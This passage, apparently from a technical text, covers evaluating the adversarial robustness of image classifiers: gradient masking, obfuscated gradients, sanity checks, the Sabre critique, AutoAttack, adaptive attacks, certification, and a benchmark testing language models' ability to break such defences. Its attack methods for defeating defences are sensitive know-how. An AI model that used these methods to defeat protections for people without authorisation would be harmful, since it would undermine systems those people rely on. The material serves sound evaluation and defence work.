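Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, connect the collapse with something close to label leaking. They compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern for each class that works across images, and that the network learns to rely on these patterns. A network that collapsed under ordinary training stayed robust when they added a training term based on the distance between each perturbation and its class's average pattern. This result supports their explanation better than the resemblance to a backdoor alone, but many unrelated changes to training also prevent the collapse.

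At 16/255, their collapsed network has 80.80% clean accuracy, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. The FGSM score is misleading even though it is lower than the clean one, as it should be for a working attack. Checking only for accuracy above the clean level would therefore miss the collapse.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines how the weights reach the non-robust state. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch. More frequent measurements showed PGD accuracy falling from 44% to 11% over 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM no longer pointed towards the harmful perturbations.

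The paper then moved gradually from a robust set of weights to the collapsed set, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Moving the weights back would therefore have barely reduced the training loss.

A short iterative attack was no better than FGSM at detecting this. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while PGD with ten steps caused errors on most images.

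The paper's proposed safeguard keeps a running average of recent weights, which drifts more slowly than the weights themselves. It resets the weights to this average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the safeguard, compared with half of the runs without it. By the paper's calculation, four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also works only if the training method keeps the average robust, so it fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

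*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network uses features shared by several classes before the collapse and has forgotten almost all of them afterwards. This fits a network that has switched to a class-specific pattern, but the measurement does not show whether the forgetting causes the collapse or results from it.

*SORA* (2026) groups the available remedies into random starts, regularisation (extra terms in the training loss) and step sizes that adapt during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, which keeps gradients aligned within the budget, takes a lot of computation because it needs a second round of backpropagation through the gradient itself. Wong and colleagues' early stopping needs only five-step PGD on one batch per epoch, but the network loses the benefit of the remaining training. In the table above,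 the network stopped early reaches 38.86% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.01% for a full run with a random start.

### Confident networks

Masking can also come from ordinary computer arithmetic. A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. With two classes, let $m$ be the true class's logit minus the other one. The probability of the wrong class and the gradient of the loss are

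$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = -\,p_{\text{wrong}}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. This doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, until the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, an error called underflow. The smallest positive number in single precision, the usual format, is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so $p_{\text{wrong}}$ underflows when $m$ exceeds about 104.

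The toy model from the discussion of FGSM has 3,072 inputs and weights of magnitude 0.01. Its output for one image was 0.7, and FGSM at 8/255 lowered that by 0.96, enough to change the label. Multiplying both logits by 200 doesn't change the predicted label for any image, so it can't change true robust accuracy, but it stops FGSM from working.

| | Logits multiplied by 200 | The same logits, divided by 200 for the attack |
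|---|---|---|
| Margin $m$ used in the loss | 140 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the wrong class | $1.6\times10^{-61}$, stored as 0 | 0.33 |
| Size of each gradient entry | $3\times10^{-61}$, stored as 0 | 0.0033 |
| Change to each pixel value | 0 | 8/255 |
| Confident network's margin afterwards | 140 | −53 |
| Its prediction | right | wrong |

In the first column, the gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero. The attack therefore returns the clean image, and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. Taking more steps doesn't help, because the image never changes. Dividing the logits by 200 before computing the loss restores the gradient, and the original network then mislabels the attacked image.

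A less extreme network can give a distorted gradient rather than a zero one. In single precision, the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. Many programs compute the gradient for the true class's logit as that probability minus 1, so it becomes zero while the gradients for the other logits stay positive. The attack then still pushes the wrong classes' scores up but no longer pushes the true class's score down.

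Training can widen margins without improving robustness. The weight-drift paper describes a change to the last layer that increases the margin but leaves every clean prediction unchanged. The gradient then shrinks exponentially, and attacks with few steps can stall where longer ones still find errors. The paper sketches how gradient masking might arise but does not prove that it happens this way in full-sized networks.

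### Defences that break the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They call it "obfuscated gradients" to distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training, as happens with FGSM training. They describe several sources of obfuscated gradients and an attack for each.

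*Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image is classified. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show FGSM which way to change the pixel. The defence still offers little protection. A pixel value of 118 rounds to 112, but if an attack adds 8, the value becomes 126 and rounds to 128, so the classifier receives a change of 16.

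Athalye and colleagues attack such a defence with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the defence normally in the forward pass and replaces the step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For rounding, the approximation can be the identity function, since the output is close to the input. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the approximation in both passes worked far less well, or not at all, on the defences where they tried it.

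*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network each time, so one gradient reflects only one random draw. Suppose a gradient entry follows a bell curve over the draws, with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the right sign only 63% of the time, but the average of 30 draws has it 97% of the time. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many draws at each step of the attack, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

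*Exploding and vanishing gradients* typically come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all these stages. In single precision, a gradient that halves at each stage underflows to zero after 150 stages, and one that doubles overflows after 128. When the repeated computation cleans up the image, the attacker can avoid differentiating through it by searching directly among images that the computation would leave unchanged.

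Athalye and colleagues applied these attacks to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine papers had argued that their methods resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially, within the budgets that the papers themselves had set. For the four of these that used CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell to 0%, 0%, 5% and 9%. (Two of the four papers had also proposed adding adversarial training, which these figures leave out.)

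Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, one of the nine, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it. Most of the papers whose defenses failed had already tested against iterative attacks, so replacing FGSM with PGD is not enough if both rely on the same obfuscated gradient.

### Narrow robustness

A network can also truly resist a weak attack and still fail against a stronger one. On PGD images from the wide natural surrogate, the wide FGSM-trained network has 56.5% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for a naturally trained network of the same design. The attack did not use the target's gradients to make these images, so masking can't explain the difference, and FGSM training did protect the network against them. But PGD images from an FGSM-trained copy reduce its accuracy to 0.0%, so the protection covers only some of the perturbations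 within the budget.

Kurakin and colleagues found a smaller gain of this kind on ImageNet. At a budget of 2/255, one-step adversarial training raised accuracy under their strongest iterative attack from 23.3% to 29.1%. At 16/255, the gain was less than one percentage point.

If masking has broken the gradient, the evaluator has to repair or replace it, for example by rescaling the logits. If the gradient works but the network is robust only to certain perturbations, the evaluator instead needs an attack that searches more of the perturbation budget. For FGSM-trained networks, such an attack is often enough. Ordinary PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and finds errors that a single step misses.

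### When an FGSM score is useful

FGSM is a reasonable attack when the loss is nearly linear throughout the budget. Mądry and colleagues report that this is often true at small budgets, where FGSM finds images similar to PGD's. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results are consistent with this, since plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked up to a budget of 5/255.

One-step training can produce verified robustness. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with FGSM from a random start and with PGD, then used an exact method to test robustness at ε = 0.1. Verified accuracy was 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Gradient masking can't inflate verified accuracy, but the exact method is too slow for CIFAR networks.

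The practical argument for FGSM is that it needs only one gradient per image, while Wong and colleagues' PGD test needs up to 500. A researcher developing a PGD-trained network can run FGSM after every epoch to catch a broken training run early, and save the slower attacks for the networks that pass. Low accuracy under FGSM shows that a network isn't robust whatever the shape of the loss, but high accuracy is useful evidence only if the loss is nearly linear. This makes FGSM a particularly poor test for networks trained on FGSM images, because that training favors a loss surface that curves in a way that makes FGSM fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment tests for near-linearity directly and needs only one more gradient per image.

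## Checking a result with sanity tests and stronger attacks

A network can score well under PGD because it is robust or because the attack failed. Sanity tests help tell these apart. Most compare two attacks, one of which should be stronger. If accuracy is higher under the attack that should be stronger, that attack isn't working properly.

### The tests, applied to an invented defence

Carlini and colleagues collected most of these tests from evaluations that had gone wrong. The table applies them to an invented CIFAR-10 defence that cleans each image before classifying it. PGD takes $T$ steps of $2.5\varepsilon/T$, so it can move farther when the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is larger. Square Attack is a query attack that tries random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified.

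| Line | Attack | Budget | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 91.0% | Baseline |
| 2 | Random signs | 8/255 | 90.6% | Pass: far weaker than FGSM |
| 3 | FGSM | 8/255 | 68.2% | Pass: below lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 71.5% | Fail: above line 3 |
| 5 | PGD, 200 steps | 8/255 | 71.3% | Pass: close to line 4 |
| 6 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 8/255 | 63.0% | Fail: far below line 4 |
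| 7 | PGD, 20 steps | 16/255 | 64.9% | Pass: below line 4 |
| 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 128/255 | 41.0% | Fail: above 10% |
| 9 | PGD images from an undefended copy | 8/255 | 57.4% | Fail: below line 6 |
| 10 | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 39.8% | Fail: below line 6 |

Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks because they can correct a bad first step. If a one-step attack does better over the whole test set, that is a reason to worry. Here FGSM succeeds on at least 330 images where PGD fails. A few such images are normal on any network, and FGSM sometimes has a small advantage when images made on one network are tested on another. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss against the iteration number for a single image. If the loss doesn't mostly move in the attacker's favour, smaller steps may help.

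White-box attacks should beat transfer attacks, because the attacker has more access. For this defence, the natural surrogate is the same network without the cleaning step, and adversarial images made on it reduce the defence's accuracy to 57.4%, lower than the best PGD run does. This reversal means that the white-box attack could be stronger, though it doesn't always mean that the defence is masking its gradients, as Mądry and colleagues showed with a wide, naturally trained network. Passing this test is only weak evidence for a defence, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They can therefore rarely refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

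Accuracy should never rise as ε grows, and it should reach zero when the budget is large enough. Line 7 passes this test, but a working attack could not produce line 8, because a budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, which limits any classifier to 10%. Accuracy under FGSM can rise with ε because the attack can overshoot, but the shape of its curve is still informative. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, plotted the average loss on FGSM images against ε for two CIFAR-10 networks. The loss rose steadily for a PGD-trained network but not for an FGSM-trained one.

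Adding steps or restarts should change accuracy little. Here, ten times as many steps lower it by only 0.2 points, so each run has converged. Ten restarts lower it by 8.5 points, so the runs are converging to different points, most of which are poor attacks. Mahdi and colleagues' network lost only 0.41 points over 20 restarts. A loss of more than about a point is a reason to keep adding restarts, unless the network has random outputs, in which case every extra try lowers accuracy even without an attack.

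Gradient-free attacks should do no better than gradient attacks, because they use less information. Line 10 is the worst failure in the table. Carlini and colleagues recommend examining the images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds for common features. They also recommend a hard-label attack, which uses only the predicted class, because a defence has fewer ways to disrupt it by accident. This attack needs many more queries, sometimes over 100,000 per image.

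PGD isn't working on this defence. True robust accuracy is at most 39.8%, so the headline score of 71.5% is at least 31.7 points too high. Counting an image as wrong if any of the attacks at 8/255 succeeds on it would probably lower the bound further. The evaluator should then remove the cleaning step and check whether PGD succeeds without it. If it does, the cleaning step is blocking the gradient.

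These tests check whether the attack works, so passing them doesn't show that a network is robust. Vivek and Babu's FGSM-trained network has 94.04% accuracy on clean images, 98.54% under white-box FGSM and 78.70% under FGSM images made on another network. These scores fail two tests, because white-box FGSM should lower accuracy below the clean score, and by more than images from another network do. I-FGSM lowers accuracy to 0.04%. With that score included, the white-box attack is the strongest, as it should be, but the network is not robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences may pass every item on their checklist, while some of the strongest defences don't satisfy all of it.

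### Sabre

Sabre, a defence by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted it in 2024. Diallo and Patras claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found several results for the Sabre defense that a correct evaluation could not have produced. Sabre kept 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn any image solid grey. Its accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under FGSM. On a set of speech recordings, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. The problems were plain enough that GPT-4 identified the ε = 0.5 and speech results when Carlini gave it the checklist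 and a screenshot of the Sabre paper.

The cause was one line of code in the evaluation, which wrapped the filter in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a method meant for steps without a useful gradient. The filter was already differentiable, so the wrapper replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. After Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 0%.

Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result and changed the code three times. Carlini broke each version with another small change:

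- The second version rounded pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. This time BPDA was the right tool, and accuracy fell to 0% on a CIFAR-10 network that Carlini had trained with their code.
- The third rounded the inputs to eight levels, so the gradient was exactly zero and accuracy under PGD appeared to be 90%. Skipping the rounding while computing the attack reduced it to 0% on their own network.
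- The fourth dropped the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Replying to an advance copy of the critique, Diallo and Patras argued that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, so higher accuracy under attack only shows that the clean samples contain noise. They accepted the grey-image argument in theory but said that it doesn't guarantee that any attack will find such an image. That is true, but in saying so they conceded the main point, that 92.66% measured the attack's failure rather than Sabre's robustness. They also argued that iterative attacks need not beat one-step attacks, because the usual code keeps perturbing images after the network already mislabels them. This can happen, but saving the successful image fixes it. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks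 for each sample, and had left attacks designed against Sabre to future work.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Many evaluations fail because the researcher has to choose the attack's settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

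The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which corrects a badly chosen step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks the loss at fixed points, which are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

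The second is Auto-PGD with a different loss, which deals with overconfident networks. If $z$ are the logits, $y$ is the true class, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits, the basic form of this loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, give a DLR loss of −0.5. Multiplying them all by 200 leaves the loss at −0.5, so scaling up the logits can't make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100. Aiming at a particular class can succeed where I-FGSM, which only pushes away from the true class, gets stuck.

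The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using a linear approximation of the boundary between two classes. It uses gradients of the logits but often works on networks that mask the gradient of the loss. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with deterministic defences and got a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases. In the exception, the results differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

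The next table gives their results for four CIFAR-10 defences: Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, networks by Wang and Zhang (2019) and by Pang and colleagues (2020), and k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. The budget is 0.031 for k-WTA and 8/255 for the others.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
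|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-WTA | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The attacks give very similar results on the PGD-trained network but widely different results on the others. Auto-PGD with the usual loss barely works against Pang and colleagues' network, and FAB fails on every image that the k-WTA network labels correctly.

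Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks under an L∞ limit, and ten had reported accuracies more than 10 points too high. The gradient-free test, which compares Square Attack with cross-entropy Auto-PGD, would have flagged six of those ten. It would have flagged only one other network, whose reported accuracy was 3 points too high. Of the four networks the test would have missed, two fell below 9% accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD alone, but the other two needed an attack with a different loss.

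The test is much less useful on MNIST. Square Attack reduced accuracy more than all three gradient attacks did on eight of the nine MNIST networks, including one with proven robustness. Failing the test on MNIST shows that the gradient attacks could be stronger, but the defence may still work.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines thirteen defences published at leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks described as adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen. The original researchers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

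k-WTA shows why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs a layer keeps, so the loss jumps between small plateaus. The gradient describes the slope of the current plateau and nothing beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. An adversarially trained k-WTA network with a reported accuracy of 50.0% fell to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left 18.50% on an adversarially trained version of the same defence. The k-WTA layers had also made adversarial training worse, since PGD training alone leaves more than 40%.

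"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. It recommends attacking the whole defence as simply as possible, identifying the component that matters most, and choosing a loss that is high only when the attack has succeeded.

### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein's version of AutoAttack for randomised defences averages 20 gradients at each step. It leaves out FAB, whose images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can make them fail. In Square Attack, it accepts a change only if the change helps on average over 20 trials. On one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier with a reported accuracy of 52.8%, the two Auto-PGD attacks with averaging alone reduced accuracy to 26.3%.

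Averaging is not enough if the attack has the wrong goal. One of the thirteen defences, with a reported detection rate of 71.4%, adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits change too much. PGD made the network abnormally confident in the wrong label. Averaging over the noise didn't remove this overconfidence, so the defence could still detect it. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class. The defence detected 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a version with several noise sources. When they added averaging, it detected none, and the classifier mislabelled every image.

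Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, it has a problem unrelated to randomness. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness.

Habibi and colleagues report that their 2026 oscillator network has 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, higher than any network on the RobustBench leaderboard. But PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduce its accuracy to 70.59%, so it fails the transfer test by 6 points. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower its accuracy further.

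Transfer attacks also give reason for caution, because adversarial images made on naturally trained surrogates lower this network's accuracy by 16 points, compared with less than 3 points for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks. A surrogate with the same oscillators might lower it further. Habibi and colleagues note that accuracy is 81.81% under Square Attack, higher than under AutoAttack, as it should be if the gradients are informative. This is weak reassurance, because randomised networks are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack fail.

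### Language models as attackers

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can break defences. They gave each model the code for a defence and 1,000 images to attack. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on the clean images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

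The best model on the published defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises (54%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises (75%) but only 6 published defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues had divided the task into four steps, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
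| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

The largest group of failures happened before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Some later failures came from poor judgment. In one case, the model replaced a missing gradient with the gradient of the sum of all pixel values, which runs without errors but doesn't depend on the label.

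These scores are out of date because language models have become much better at programming since early 2025. The benchmark still directly tests the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since a program can check whether an attack succeeded by measuring accuracy on the finished images.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted label, which gives accuracy at every budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several such attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They used 17 networks to decide how to divide a fixed number of forward and backward passes among the attacks, then tested the combined attack on 13 others.

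Across the full range of L∞ budgets, the largest attack ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks. It had no advantage at the standard budget alone. Eight of the 13 networks were trained on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on five of these and was 0.1 to 0.5 points weaker on the other three. Each comparison used 1,000 images, so the largest difference was five images. Such close agreement between attacks with very different designs makes it less likely that either is missing many errors.

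The ensemble can save computation when comparing defences, because more passes can only lower a network's curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 passes per image is already below an older network's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop testing the new one. However, all of the ensemble's attacks use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues note that it can't fairly test defences that mask gradients, so for an unfamiliar defence it complements Square Attack and adaptive attacks rather than replacing them.

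### Certification

Attacks give only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which stronger attacks may lower. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. It is the share of images with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

A simple method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each pixel value $x_i$ becomes the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$. A weighted sum with weights $w_i$ can then move by at most $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$ in either direction. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The image is certified if the true class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest possible logit.

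In the toy model with 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01, a perturbation of 8/255 can lower the output by up to 0.96. An output of 0.7 could therefore become negative, so the method does not certify an image with that output. This is correct because FGSM changes the image's label. At 4/255 the output can fall by at most 0.48, so it stays positive and the method certifies the image.

With several layers, the ranges become too wide. Suppose two units always output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the units as independent and allows anything from −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an image that is robust. More exact methods avoid some of this error but quickly become too slow for large networks.

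The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks can be nearly equal. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, trained to make such proofs possible, has a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The paper that introduced the network had reported 96.38% under attack, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

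On CIFAR-10 the gap is much harder to close. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that, at large perturbation budgets, provable defences could not yet match the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. Carlini and colleagues prefer a proof, where one is available, to a failed attack, but they point out that the proof covers only the images the verifier checked.
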